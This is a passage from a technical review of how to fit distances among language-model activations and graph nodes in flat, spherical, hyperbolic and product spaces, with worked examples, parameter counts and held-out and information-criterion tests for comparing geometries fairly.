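Tabaghi and colleagues also rank all pairs of items from farthest to nearest and count how far down the list they must go before every item has appeared. For random groups of 20 places, the counts resembled those of flat space when the places were all in Illinois and those of a sphere when they were spread across the world. The sign of the curvature can therefore be inferred from the order of the distances alone. But the comparison needs reference points drawn from an assumed distribution in each space, and a different distribution could change which space matches best.

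### Tokens with very large norms

In many language models, a few tokens have activation vectors far longer than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports them only at the first token in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B. In LLaMA2-7B they also occurred at the first period or line break, and in Mistral-7B at punctuation and words such as "and" and "of". *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a coordinate with a value of 17,536 at the first token of one model, compared with a maximum of 378 in a version with modified attention.

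Sun and colleagues found that the extreme values appear early and vanish near the end. In Llama 2 7B, they appear at the 4th of 64 sequential attention and feed-forward components and vanish at the 62nd. The tokens with these values could therefore be the only reason the best-fitting space changes between a middle layer and the last one.

Suppose the first of a text's 100 tokens is 1,000 from each of the others, which are all 10 apart from one another. The 99 pairs that include the first token contribute 99,000,000 to the sum of squared distances, and the other 4,851 pairs contribute 485,100, or about 0.5 percent of the total. An embedding that puts the other 99 tokens at a single point, 1,000 from the first, loses every distance among them. Its stress is still only √(485,100/99,485,100) = 0.07, which looks like a good fit, but its average distortion of 0.98 shows that the fit is poor.

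The outlier also prevents curvature from improving the fit to the other tokens' distances. The radius of curvature has to be 200 for the first token to lie at a dimensionless radius of 5. The ordinary tokens then lie within 0.05 of one another in the same units, and hyperbolic space is practically flat at that scale.

Scores that divide by the largest distance have a related weakness. Yang and colleagues use Gromov hyperbolicity, which takes four points, adds the distances of opposite pairs in the three possible ways, and halves the difference between the two largest sums. The result is zero for a tree. Divided by the largest distance, it cannot exceed 0.01 in a text like this one, whatever shape the 99 ordinary tokens form within a spread of 10, so the first token alone makes the text look like a tree. (Their published values are hard to interpret for another reason. Many are close to 1,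 but their formula cannot give more than 0.5 for distances that satisfy the triangle inequality.)

Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models*, had to correct their results for this reason. These models process chains of amino acids as text, and an early version of the study included the tokens that mark the start or end of a chain. Removing them raised the estimated number of dimensions but had no significant effect on an analysis based on nearest neighbors. Ning and colleagues usually leave out the first token, or keep it and scale all activations to length 1. Scaling discards any information in the lengths of the ordinary tokens' activations, so it is worth fitting the distances both ways.

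## Fitting the distances in each space and in products of spaces

Researchers fit a distance matrix with either an exact or an iterative method. An exact method calculates the points in a single pass and recovers them perfectly if the distances come from the chosen space. An iterative method starts from a trial placement and gradually moves the points to reduce the error. Distances among activations almost never match a low-dimensional space exactly, so most comparisons rely on iterative fits. Exact methods still show what conditions distances must meet to fit each space, and they provide good starting points for iterative fits.

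### Exact fits by eigendecomposition

Each exact method turns the distances into products of coordinates and then recovers the coordinates by eigendecomposition. This writes a symmetric n-by-n table A as

A = λ₁q₁q₁ᵀ + … + λₙqₙqₙᵀ,

where the eigenvalues λ are numbers and the eigenvectors q are mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, with one entry per item.

The method for flat space is classical multidimensional scaling:

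1. Square every distance.
2. From each entry subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½. The entries are now the dot products of the points' position vectors, measured from their center.
3. Find the d largest eigenvalues, and use √λₖ times the i-th entry of qₖ as the k-th coordinate of item i.

The sphere needs no centering, because cos(δ/R) is already the dot product of two unit vectors. The researcher fills the table with these cosines, keeps the d + 1 largest eigenvalues and rescales each resulting vector to length 1.

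For hyperbolic space, *Hydra* (Keller-Ressel and Nargang, 2019) uses a matrix with entries cosh(δ/R). In an exact fit, each entry equals x₀y₀ − x₁y₁ − … − x_dy_d, the expression inside the arcosh in the hyperboloid distance. The largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector give x₀. The d most negative eigenvalues, with their signs reversed, and their eigenvectors give the other coordinates.

The eigenvalues show whether an exact fit exists at the chosen curvature:

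| Space | Entry for a pair at distance δ | Eigenvalues in an exact fit |
|---|---|---|
| E^d | −½δ², centered | at most d positive, none negative |
| S^d | cos(δ/R) | at most d + 1 positive, none negative |
| H^d | cosh(δ/R) | one positive, at most d negative |

All remaining eigenvalues are zero. The sphere also requires that no distance exceed πR. *Hyperbolic Distance Matrices* (2020) proves that the hyperbolic condition is both necessary and sufficient, so a table with ones on the diagonal, no entry below 1 and this pattern of eigenvalues always comes from points in H^d. *Hyperbolic distance matrix completion* (2026) shows that if the points' hyperboloid coordinates span r dimensions, there are exactly r − 1 negative eigenvalues, so the number of negative eigenvalues is the smallest d for which H^d fits the distances exactly.

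The next table shows the results of the three methods for the four-cycle, the tripod, and a modified tripod. The leaves of the modified tripod are 1.79 apart instead of 2, because 1.79 is their distance in H^2 when the edges have length 1.

| | Flat | Sphere, R = 2/π | Hyperbolic, R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cycle | 2, 2, 0, −1 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 7.85, 1.68, −2.76, −2.76 |
| Tripod, leaves 2 apart | 2, 2, 0, −0.25 | 2, 2, 1, −1 | 9.38, 0.15, −2.76, −2.76 |
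| Tripod, leaves 1.79 apart | 1.60, 1.60, 0, −0.05 | 1.95, 1.95, 1, −0.89 | 8.14, 0, −2.07, −2.07 |

Only two of the nine fits are exact. The four-cycle has two positive eigenvalues and no negative ones on the sphere, so it fits on a circle, S^1. The last tripod has one positive and two negative eigenvalues in hyperbolic space, so it fits in H^2. The ordinary tripod nearly fits in hyperbolic space, but has a small second positive eigenvalue of 0.15. This eigenvalue stays above zero at every curvature, consistent with the earlier result that no hyperbolic fit of the tripod is perfect.

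The sizes of the unwanted eigenvalues cannot be compared across columns because the three tables contain different quantities. To compare the spaces, the researcher has to calculate the fitted distances and measure their distortion.

### When the distances do not fit exactly

With real data, the method drops the unwanted eigenvalues. Keller-Ressel and Nargang prove that this minimizes the strain, which is the sum of squared differences between the entries cosh(δ/R) and the corresponding products of fitted coordinates. Minimizing stress directly in hyperbolic space has no such guarantee (*Strain-Minimizing Hyperbolic Network Embeddings with Landmarks*, 2022).

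Minimizing strain does not necessarily minimize distortion, though. The hyperbolic cosine grows exponentially, so strain depends mostly on the longest distances. At R = 1, lengthening a distance of 1 by 0.1 changes its entry by about 0.13, while lengthening a distance of 10 by the same amount changes its entry by about 1,160.

The guarantee also covers coordinates that lie off the hyperboloid, so a further step must move the points onto it. Keller-Ressel and Nargang use the positive eigenvector to set each point's distance from the origin and the negative ones to set its direction. De Sa and colleagues discard the positive eigenvector and calculate x₀ from the other coordinates. The two methods agree if the distances are exactly hyperbolic, but not otherwise. For the ordinary tripod at R = 1, the first method puts the leaves 1.20 from the root and 2.16 from one another, with an average distortion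 of 0.141. The second puts them 1.11 from the root and exactly 2 from one another, with an average distortion of 0.056.

Both methods need a value for R in advance. In *Spherical and Hyperbolic Embeddings of Data*, Wilson, Hancock and colleagues determine it from the distances. According to *Neighborhood Growth Determines Geometric Priors for Relational Representation Learning* (2019), their method looks for the radius that brings one particular eigenvalue as close to zero as possible. For the four-cycle on a sphere, this is the smallest eigenvalue. Multiplied by R², it is −1 in the flat limit, −0.50 at R = 1 and 0 at the correct radius, R = 2/π. Without the factor of R², it would also approach zero as R grows. *Neighborhood Growth* cautions that the approach is valid only for distances that fit exactly, and becomes inaccurate on heterogeneous data.

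### Iterative fits

An iterative method minimizes a loss, a single number that measures the error of the whole placement. Stress is a common choice. The gradient of the loss shows how it changes with each coordinate, and in flat space the update subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient from each point. On a curved surface, that would move the point off the surface. On the hyperboloid, with a∘b = a₀b₀ − a₁b₁ − … − a_db_d, one step for a point x works as follows:

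1. Compute g, the ordinary gradient with respect to the d + 1 coordinates of x.
2. Reverse the sign of g₀ to obtain h. This accounts for the way the hyperboloid measures length.
3. Remove the part of h that points off the surface: w = h − (h∘x)x.
4. Move a distance t = η‖w‖ along the shortest path in the direction opposite to w, where ‖w‖ = √(−w∘w). The new point is cosh(t)x − sinh(t)w/‖w‖.

For example, a step of length 0.5 from (1, 0, 0) along the second coordinate leads to (1.128, 0.521, 0), which is on the hyperboloid because 1.128² − 0.521² ≈ 1. Adding 0.5 to the coordinate directly would give (1, 0.5, 0), which is off the hyperboloid. The same procedure works on the sphere with the ordinary dot product, cosine and sine, and without the sign change.

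De Sa and colleagues recommend a loss built from squared distances. The derivative of the hyperbolic distance has a singularity where two fitted points meet, but the derivative of its square is continuous.

The starting placement of the points also affects the fit. Keller-Ressel and Nargang minimized stress in H^2 for six networks of 34 to 11,174 nodes, starting either from random points or from an adjusted version of their exact method's result. Starting from the adjusted result reduced computing time by about 30 to 50 percent and gave a lower average stress on all six networks. On a Facebook network, stress was about 40 percent lower.

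### Learning the curvature

Iterative fits can also adjust the curvature. The usual approach keeps the points on the hyperboloid of curvature −1 and multiplies all their distances by R:

f(x, y) = R · arcosh(x∘y).

This is the distance in a space of curvature −1/R², so learning the scale factor R is the same as learning the curvature. For a given placement, the R that minimizes stress is Σδf₁ / Σf₁², where f₁ is a pair's distance at R = 1 and the sums are over all pairs. The optimizer can alternate between updating the points and updating R, using either this formula or gradient steps for R.

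Flat space doesn't need R, because enlarging the coordinates has the same effect. Increasing R makes a curved space closer to flat but can't change the sign of its curvature, so hyperbolic and spherical spaces need separate fits.

Some researchers set the scale by a rule instead. Miller and colleagues describe a rule for the sphere that multiplies all distances by π/δ_max, where δ_max is the largest distance, and one for hyperbolic space that rescales the distances so that the largest is 10. The spherical rule gives the right scale for the four-cycle, whose opposite points belong on opposite sides of the sphere. But if the data cover only a small patch of a sphere, it stretches them over half the circumference and makes the spherical fit look worse than it should.

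### Minimizing one measure and reporting another

The four-cycle, with sides of 1 and diagonals of 2, also shows how the result can change when the loss differs from the reported measure. Classical scaling fits it in the plane as a square. The other criteria below do too if the search covers only squares, but each criterion gives a different size.

| Quantity minimized | Side | Diagonal | Average distortion | Stress |
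|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain | 1.41 | 2.00 | 0.276 | 0.239 |
| Stress | 1.21 | 1.71 | 0.187 | 0.169 |
| Average distortion | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.098 | 0.239 |

Suppose a researcher uses classical scaling for flat space, minimizes average distortion in hyperbolic space at curvature −1, and reports average distortion for both. The best hyperbolic square scores 0.106, far below the flat score of 0.276, so the cycle appears hyperbolic. If the researcher instead minimizes average distortion in both spaces, the flat score falls to 0.098 and the ranking reverses.

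Published comparisons can have the same mismatch. De Sa and colleagues fitted a network of 516 diseases with several methods and reported each method's best score over dimensions from 2 to 200. Classical scaling in flat space had an average distortion of 0.595, compared with 0.080 for an iterative hyperbolic fit. But flat space scored slightly higher on mean average precision, 0.999 compared with 0.995. This measures how well each node's neighbors in the network rank among its nearest fitted points, and ignores the distances themselves. Classical scaling therefore preserved the neighborhoods almost perfectly, and part of its high distortion may arise because it minimizes strain rather than distortion.

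The measures can also rank methods differently within one space. On a network of PhD advisers and students, the exact hyperbolic method had half the average distortion of the iterative one (0.149 against 0.298) but a much lower mean average precision (0.463 against 0.799). De Sa and colleagues attribute the exact method's low precision scores to rounding errors.

### Product spaces and signatures

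Many graphs have both loops and branches, and no single curvature suits both. *Learning Mixed-Curvature Representations in Product Spaces*, by Gu and colleagues, combines spaces instead. A point in a product space consists of one point in each factor, and squared distances add across factors:

d(x, y)² = d₁(x₁, y₁)² + d₂(x₂, y₂)² + …

Two items that are 3 apart in the first factor and 4 apart in the second are therefore 5 apart in the product. A product's signature lists its factors. For example, H^2 × S^1 has three dimensions, two from a hyperbolic plane and one from a circle.

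Flat factors merge, so E^2 × E^3 is just E^5, but curved factors do not. H^2 × H^2 differs from H^4 because it contains flat surfaces, such as the product of a straight line in the first factor and one in the second.

A one-dimensional factor has no intrinsic curvature. H^1 is the same as E^1, and S^1 differs from them only in that it closes on itself, so the cylinder E^1 × S^1 is flat. A good fit in a product with an S^1 factor is therefore evidence of a loop, but not of positive curvature.

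To fit a product, the optimizer updates the points factor by factor and learns a separate R for each curved factor, so a product has more free parameters than a single space. The exact methods do not carry over directly because they need the distances within each factor, and the data contain only the combined distance.

### Choosing a signature from triangles

Fitting every possible signature is impractical, so Gu and colleagues estimate a suitable one from the distances. They use the midpoint formula that earlier gave the bound for the four-cycle. Take a triangle with corners a, b and c, and let m be the midpoint of the side bc. Then calculate

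ξ = [d(a, m)² + ¼d(b, c)² − ½d(a, b)² − ½d(a, c)²] / 2d(a, m).

In flat space, ξ is zero. If the side lengths are fixed, the distance from a to m grows with the curvature, as *Asymptotically Normal Estimation of Local Latent Network Curvature* (2022) illustrates for equilateral triangles. So ξ is positive on a sphere and negative in hyperbolic space.

In a graph, m can be any node with two neighbors b and c that are 2 steps apart. The table shows three cases in which a is k steps from m.

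| Graph | Position of a | d(a, b) | d(a, c) | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | beyond b | k − 1 | k + 1 | 0 |
| Cycle of 2k nodes | opposite m | k − 1 | k − 1 | 1 |
| Tree | on a third branch from m | k + 1 | k + 1 | −1 |

In the cycle, for instance, the numerator is k² + 1 − (k − 1)² = 2k, and dividing by 2k gives 1.

The estimate for m is the average over all other nodes a. On a cycle with an even number of nodes n, only the node opposite m contributes, so the average is 1/(n − 1), which is 1/3 for the four-cycle but only 0.026 for a cycle of 40 nodes. At the root of the tripod, the third leaf contributes −1 and the other two contribute 0, so the average is −1/3. The average is also about −1/3 in a large tree with three equal branches at m, so long cycles are much harder to detect than branching.

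The value for a single triangle can be misleading. On a square grid with b to the right of m and c above m, the value is 1 for every a above and to the right of m and −1 for every a below and to the left, and these two groups cancel in the average. The value also doesn't give a radius of curvature, because it is −1 whenever a lies on a third branch, whatever the distance k.

ξ is therefore mainly useful for suggesting which types of factor to try. Consistently negative estimates suggest hyperbolic factors, consistently positive ones suggest spherical factors, and a mixture suggests a product. Activations don't come with a graph, so a researcher first has to build one or find items that lie close to midpoints. Building a graph again raises the problem of choosing the number of neighbors.

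Chlenski, Du and colleagues (2025) present *Manify*, a Python library that fits distance matrices in product spaces by the method of Gu and colleagues. It also calculates the triangle estimate and Gromov hyperbolicity. They list the triangle estimate among the parts that still need careful validation against the original. Their example code divides all distances in a network of political blogs by the largest, then fits the network in S^4, starting at curvature 1. That division tends to hide curvature, so a user testing for curvature should check that the fit also adjusts the scale.

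### The experiments of Gu and colleagues

Gu and colleagues tested product spaces on artificial graphs of 40 nodes, each fitted in three dimensions. The average distortions for the cycle and the tree were:

| Graph | E^3 | H^3 | S^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 0.1064 | 0.1638 | 0.0007 |
| Tree | 0.1483 | 0.0321 | 0.1605 |

For a ring of trees, the best space was H^2 × S^1, with a distortion of 0.0616. S^1, the circle, can represent the ring, and H^2, the hyperbolic plane, can represent the trees. He and colleagues later used the same three types of graph in their six-dimensional comparison and got similar results.

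Later work used these experiments as a model because the expected answer was known for each graph and the fits agreed with it. The experiments are better evidence for the rankings than for the individual scores, because the hyperbolic score for the cycle, like the one He and colleagues reported, is not the lowest possible.

In ten dimensions, Gu and colleagues fitted the distances between cities and in a network of PhD advisers and students, a power grid and a Facebook network. A product of spaces had the lowest average distortion each time. The best product was two five-dimensional spheres for the cities (by a small margin), five hyperbolic planes for the PhD network, and H^5 × S^5 for the power grid and the Facebook network. On the Facebook network, average distortion fell 32.55 percent, from 0.0596 in H^10, the best single space, to 0.0402 in H^5 × S^5. The correct geometry of these graphs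 was not known, so the lower distortion shows that the product describes the distances more closely, but not that it is the right space.

### How the candidates limit the conclusion

A comparison can only rank the spaces it includes. Celińska-Kopczyńska and Kopczyński (2024), in *Modelling brain connectomes networks*, tested this with 21 connectomes, which are maps of neural connections, from eight species. Earlier studies had favored the hyperbolic plane over flat space for such networks. Celińska-Kopczyńska and Kopczyński added three-dimensional spaces and several less familiar geometries:

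- Solv has two horizontal directions and a vertical one. Moving up stretches distances along one horizontal direction exponentially and shrinks them along the other, so the space can hold two hierarchies that branch in opposite directions.
- Nil is a twisted version of flat space, in which walking around a horizontal loop raises or lowers the walker by an amount equal to the loop's area. The volume of a ball grows as the fourth power of its radius, faster than in E^3 but slower than in H^3.
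- Twist applies the same idea to a hyperbolic plane with an added vertical direction.

They placed the nodes on grids of about 20,000 points in most of these spaces, searched for the placement that best predicted which nodes were connected, and compared repeated runs for each pair of geometries. The best geometry overall was H^3 for five networks, flat space for five (in one case a flat space that closes on itself), Solv for four, Twist for three, Nil for one, and a discrete tree for the three rat networks. Solv, Twist and Nil were thus best for eight of the 21 networks, and a study limited to flat, spherical and hyperbolic space would have assigned each of those eight to another geometry.

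Even for a single network, the best geometry depended on the measure. For two human cortex networks, flat space was best by the likelihood of the connections, but S^3 was best by mean average precision. For most networks, the geometries' best scores were also close. The study did not measure distortion, so the best geometry might change again if fitted distances were compared.

Li, Mukuta and colleagues (2026), in *SL(n) Representation Learning*, did measure average distortion. They introduce a space whose points are n-by-n matrices with determinant 1. At every point, its curvature is positive in some directions and negative in others. These directions interact, whereas a product of spaces keeps them in separate factors. The table gives their results for KEGG, a biological network, in 15 dimensions.

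| Space | Average distortion |
|---|---|
| S^15 | 0.0992 |
| E^15 | 0.0953 |
| H^15 | 0.0905 |
| S^5 × H^5 × E^5 | 0.0724 |
| The same product, with separate curvatures κ₁ and κ₂ | 0.0613 |
| SL(4) | 0.0586 |

Of the first three spaces, hyperbolic space fits best, with 5 percent less distortion than flat space. But the product with separate curvatures has 32 percent less distortion than H^15, which suggests that the network is not uniformly hyperbolic. In 63 dimensions, SL(8) had a distortion of 0.0329, compared with 0.0591 for the best product.

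There are also far too many possible products to search. With 64 dimensions and fixed curvature magnitudes, Li and colleagues count 11,555,651,398 signatures. Counting the same way gives 18 signatures in three dimensions and 1,215 in ten. These counts include H^1 and E^1 separately, so there are somewhat fewer distinct spaces. The best signature in a published table is therefore usually the best of a small selection.

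In their tests of SL(n), Li and colleagues replace the true distance with a formula that is faster to compute but can violate the triangle inequality, so part of the improvement may come from this extra freedom. They also match spaces of matrices by matrix size rather than by number of dimensions. For example, they compare SL(8) with the space of symmetric positive definite 8-by-8 matrices, which has only 36 dimensions.

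They also trained on some pairs of nodes and measured distortion on others, which is not possible when a space is fitted to a complete distance matrix. In one setting, enlarging the matrices from 12-by-12 to 16-by-16 reduced the training loss by a factor of about 109 but raised the distortion on the test pairs by 33.5 percent. The larger space would have looked better if they had measured the error only on the training pairs.

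## Making the number of free parameters equal

When two spaces of equal dimension give different distortions, part of the difference may come from how flexible each space is. Placing a point takes six numbers in either H^6 or E^6, but a hyperbolic fit can also adjust its curvature, and a product of spaces has even more freedom. The more flexible space can reach a lower distortion even when the data have no curved structure.

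### The flat limit

If the radius of curvature R is a free parameter, a large enough R brings a hyperbolic or spherical fit as close as desired to the best flat fit. The lowest possible distortion in H^d or S^d is therefore never higher than in E^d.

Usually one of the two curved spaces does strictly better. Bachmann, Bécigneul and Ganea (2019), in *Constant Curvature Graph Convolutional Networks*, join the three geometries into one family with a single curvature κ, which can be negative, zero or positive. A point has d coordinates whatever the value of κ. For small κ, the distance between points x and y is approximately

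2‖x − y‖ − 2κ(‖x − y‖³/3 + (x · y)‖x − y‖).

The paper prints the formula with the last length squared, which gives the wrong units. The distance and the stress of a fit both change smoothly as κ passes through zero. At the best flat fit, small movements of the points cannot lower the stress, but a small change in κ almost always can. If a slightly negative κ raises the stress, a slightly positive κ lowers it.

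Small errors can make a curved space fit a flat square better than a plane does. If the square's corners are 1 from its center, its sides are 1.41 and its diagonals 2. If errors make both diagonals 1 percent too long, the best flat fit has a stress of 0.005, but a sphere fits all six distances exactly, with the corners at a dimensionless radius of about 0.34. If the diagonals are 1 percent too short, the hyperbolic plane fits exactly instead. When errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, the sphere fits best half the time and the hyperbolic plane the other half.

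The family also lets a researcher replace three separate fits with one in which κ can take either sign. This requires coordinates that stay finite as the curvature goes to zero. *Mixed-curvature Variational Autoencoders* (Skopek, Ganea and Bécigneul, 2019) points out that on the hyperboloid even the origin moves off to infinity in that limit. Both that paper and the work of Bachmann and colleagues use stereographic coordinates, which remain finite and match the Poincaré ball when κ is negative. *Nested Inductive Bias Framework for SPD Manifold Learning* (2026) uses the same family.

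### Counting parameters

The number of coordinates overstates the freedom of a fit, because moving all the points together changes no distance. In E^d there are d independent shifts and d(d − 1)/2 independent rotations, which makes d(d + 1)/2 motions. Izmestiev (2017), in *Statics and kinematics of frameworks in Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry*, gives the same number for S^d and H^d, as long as the points do not all lie in a subspace of lower dimension. A fit of n points in E^d therefore has

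nd − d(d + 1)/2

free parameters. A single curved space has one more, its curvature. A product with factors of dimension d₁, d₂ and so on, adding up to d, has

nd − Σ dᵢ(dᵢ + 1)/2 + (number of curved factors).

*Sample-Efficient Geometry Reconstruction from Euclidean Distances using Non-Convex Optimization* (2024) gives a formula that can be used to check the flat count. An n-by-n symmetric table with r nonzero eigenvalues has nr − r(r − 1)/2 free parameters. The table of dot products in classical scaling has d nonzero eigenvalues, and centering reduces its effective size to n − 1. For 100 points in ten dimensions, the formula gives 99 × 10 − 45 = 945, which matches the flat count of 1,000 − 55.

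| Space | Motions | Curvatures | Parameters, 20 points | 100 points | 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E^10 | 55 | 0 | 145 | 945 | 9,945 |
| H^10 | 55 | 1 | 146 | 946 | 9,946 |
| H^5 × S^5 | 30 | 2 | 172 | 972 | 9,972 |
| Five copies of H^2 | 15 | 5 | 190 | 990 | 9,990 |
| E^11 | 66 | 0 | 154 | 1,034 | 10,934 |
| Distances to fit | | | 190 | 4,950 | 499,500 |

An embedding in five copies of H^2 has 45 more free parameters than one in E^10. Five are curvatures, and the other 40 arise because the product of hyperbolic planes has fewer symmetries. In E^10, rotations leave all distances unchanged, so it doesn't matter how the ten coordinates are divided into five pairs. If each pair instead describes a point on a hyperbolic plane, rotations that mix the pairs do change the distances. Fitting the embedding therefore includes finding the best such rotation, which takes 40 numbers to specify.

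These extra parameters matter most for small data sets. With 20 points, five copies of H^2 have as many parameters as there are distances, so a low distortion would mean little. With 1,000 points, the 45 extra parameters are less than half a percent of the total. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2015) leaves the motions out of its count because they make no difference when n is large. Extra parameters alone are unlikely to explain a large gain on a large network, such as the one-third reduction that Gu and colleagues obtained with H^5 × S^5, which has only 26 more parameters than H^10.

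### Stored numbers, fixed curvatures and learned weights

Five copies of H^2 have ten dimensions but store 15 numbers per point, because each hyperboloid uses one extra coordinate. A researcher who matched the spaces by stored numbers would compare them with E^15 instead of E^10. Scaling vectors of ten numbers to length 1 gives S^9, so treating the result as S^10 is the opposite mistake. For 100 points, the missing dimension removes 90 parameters, which is twice the number by which five copies of H^2 exceed E^10.

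Some studies fix the curvature, as Keller-Ressel and Nargang did at −1 in all their hyperbolic fits. Such a fit has as many parameters as a flat one but does not include the flat fit as a limit, so whether it has lower distortion than the flat fit may depend on the units of the original distances.

A curvature set before training can still be a fitted parameter. *DyERNIE* (2020), a method for databases of facts that change over time, estimates the curvatures from the data in advance because learning them interfered with the rest of the training. It then chooses the final signature by performance on a validation set. Anyone who tries several curvatures and keeps the best should count the curvature as a parameter. The same goes for any map learned along with the fit, such as the extra matrix in the Poincaré probe.

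Some added parameters don't let a space fit any new distances. Nguyen-Van, Le and Ta (2023), in *Improving Heterogeneous Graph Learning with Weighted Mixed-Curvature Product Manifold*, multiply the squared distance in each factor by a learned weight. For a cycle in H^2 × S^1, distortion fell from 0.110 to 0.104 with the weights. But a weight of s has the same effect as multiplying that factor's R by √s. If the unweighted fit could already adjust R, the weights allowed no new set of distances, and the improvement must have come from the training. Both scores are also far from the best possible, because H^2 × S^1 can fit a cycle exactly, with every node at the same point of H^2 and the nodes evenly spaced around S^1.

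### Choosing among many signatures

The signature is also chosen to fit the data. According to *Neural Latent Geometry Search* (2023), a researcher has to choose the number of factors and the type, dimension and curvature of each. *Gromov-Hausdorff Distances for Comparing Product Manifolds of Model Spaces* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, Arroyo and colleagues, 2023) states that no principled technique exists for finding the best signature. Researchers use rules of thumb instead. *Linear Classifiers in Product Space Forms* (2021) builds a product by adding two-dimensional factors one at a time. *Spectro-Riemannian Graph Neural Networks* (2025) chooses factors according to how many of a graph's edges have positive or negative curvature, and does not claim that the result is optimal.

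Keeping the best of many fits lowers the reported distortion even if all the signatures are equally good. If the fits' distortions are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of 12 is on average 1.6 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 240 is 2.8 below. Flat space has only one signature in each dimension, so it gets far fewer fits unless the researcher gives it as many random starts as all the product spaces combined.

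### Scoring on held-out distances

If a fit uses its extra freedom to match errors in individual distances, it should do worse on distances that it has not seen. The test works as follows:

1. Set aside a random tenth of the distances.
2. Fit each space to the remaining distances.
3. Calculate the missing distances from the fitted points, and measure their distortion.
4. Repeat with a different tenth until every distance has been set aside once, then average the scores.

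Each item must keep enough distances to determine its position. *Consistency of Maximum Likelihood for Continuous-Space Network Models I* (2017) notes that a point in E^d is determined by its distances to d + 1 other points in general position, and a point in H^2 by its distances to three. In ten dimensions, each item therefore needs at least 11 distances, a requirement that is easy to meet with 100 items but not with 15.

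An iterative fit can handle missing distances just by leaving those pairs out of its loss. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* does this with a mask, a table with 1 for each known distance and 0 for each missing one. The method in *Hyperbolic Distance Matrices* also allows for missing distances. In principle, missing distances do not favor any of the three single spaces. The known distances can be treated as rigid bars that join the points into a framework, and according to *Projective background of the infinitesimal rigidity of frameworks* (2008), corresponding frameworks in flat, hyperbolic and spherical space have the same number of degrees of freedom.

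A small example uses the square's corners, W, X, Y and Z, and its center, N. These five points have ten distances. We hold out the distance from N to Z and fit the other nine by minimizing stress. The table compares two cases. In the first, the points lie in a plane and errors make both diagonals 1 percent too long. In the second, the points lie on a sphere, with the same sides and the same long diagonals, so N is 1.01 from every corner.

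| | Flat plane | Sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Flat points with errors: stress on the nine distances | 0.00477 | 0.00265 |
| Prediction for NZ, which should be 1.000 | 1.011 | 1.020 |
| Points on a sphere: stress on the nine distances | 0.00476 | 0 |
| Prediction for NZ, which should be 1.010 | 0.999 | 1.010 |

The sphere has the lower stress in both cases, but it predicts the missing distance better only when the points really lie on a sphere. In the flat case, the spherical fit reproduces the diagonal XZ at its mistaken length of 2.02. N is 1 from X, which leaves 1.02 for the distance from N to Z. The flat fit cannot match both the long diagonals and the sides, so it shortens XZ to 2.011, which brings its prediction closer to the true distance.

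A single held-out distance can favor the wrong space by chance, so the procedure averages over all of them. The test detects a fit that has adapted to errors in single distances, but not one that has adapted to noise in the activations themselves. If an activation is noisy, the errors in all its distances, including those held out, are consistent with each other, so a fit that has adapted to the noise will also predict the held-out distances well.

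### Penalized likelihood

Another remedy is to charge each space for its parameters. The Bayesian information criterion does this with the score

m ln(SSE/m) + k ln m,

where m is the number of distances, SSE is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. The space with the lowest score wins. For 100 points, m is 4,950 and each parameter costs ln 4,950 ≈ 8.5. To beat E^10, the stress has to fall by 0.09 percent in H^10, by 2.3 percent in H^5 × S^5 and by 3.8 percent in five copies of H^2.

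The formula assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance for every pair. Liu, Lubold and colleagues (2022) use nearly the same error model in *Bayesian Hyperbolic Multidimensional Scaling*, but rule out negative distances. They found that the errors of their fits to four graphs were close to normal. They choose the curvature by minimizing stress and use two dimensions by default. Their model predicts distances better than a flat one in simulations, but all the simulated data come from hyperbolic space, so the simulations do not show how the two would compare on flat data.

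Independence is the assumption least likely to hold for activations. One badly placed item affects 99 of the 4,950 distances, so the data contain much less information than m independent distances would, and the thresholds above are too low. If a curved space fails to reach them, this comparison gives no reason to prefer it, and even reaching them is only weak evidence for it.

### Resampling items instead of pairs

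The same dependence makes the error bars on the average distortion too small if a researcher treats the 4,950 distances as independent observations. If each pair's error is the sum of one contribution from each of its two items, the usual standard error is too small by a factor of √(n − 1), or about ten for 100 items.

Refitting the curved and flat spaces to random halves of the items gives a rough error bar for the curved space's advantage. For each half, the researcher records the difference in distortion between the two spaces. The spread of these differences serves as the error bar, because the spread of a simple average across random halves is about the same as its standard error in the full set. Drawing items with replacement would include some of them twice, and average distortion would then divide by the zero distance between copies. The refits also show how stable κ is. If its sign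 changes from one half to another, the data do not determine the sign of the curvature.

### A range of dimensions and nested selection

Reporting distortion for a range of dimensions shows how a curved space's advantage compares with the benefit of adding flat dimensions. For 100 points, going from E^10 to E^11 adds 89 parameters, more than any of the ten-dimensional products in the table gains. If a ten-dimensional curved space also has lower distortion than E^11, its parameter count is unlikely to be the reason. If E^11 has lower distortion, the curved space's advantage is smaller than the benefit of one more flat dimension. The 96-node tree of He and colleagues had less distortion in four hyperbolic dimensions than in fifty flat ones, which is far more than this test requires.

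When the signature comes from a search, the held-out distances must play no part in the choice. This requires two levels of splitting:

1. Set aside a test set of distances.
2. Divide the remaining distances into a training set and a validation set.
3. Fit every signature to the training set, with flat space receiving as many starts in total as the curved signatures together.
4. Choose the curved signature with the lowest distortion on the validation set, and refit it and flat space to all the distances outside the test set.
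5. Compare the two on the test set.
6. Repeat with new splits, and report how often each signature was the choice.

If the search selects a different product space from split to split, it has not found the geometry of the data, even if product spaces give lower distortion than flat space on every split.

### The biological-pathway study

McNeela, Sala and Gitter (2024), in *Product Manifold Representations for Learning on Biological Pathways*, ran one of the larger searches over signatures. They used 3,134 graphs of interactions among genes, proteins and other molecules in cells. They tried 63 signatures with up to three hyperbolic, three spherical and three flat factors, and ran each signature at four learning rates, for a total of 252 fits per graph.

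The best product had lower average distortion than flat space on every pathway, and on many the reduction was more than half. McNeela and colleagues note that a product should always have lower distortion, because flat space is a special case of a product, and that the size of the improvement is what matters. The search also included more attempts with curved products. Three of the 63 signatures contain only flat factors and are practically the same space, so flat space had 12 fits and the curved signatures had 240. A reduction of more than half is probably too large to come from the extra attempts alone, but smaller gains are harder to interpret.

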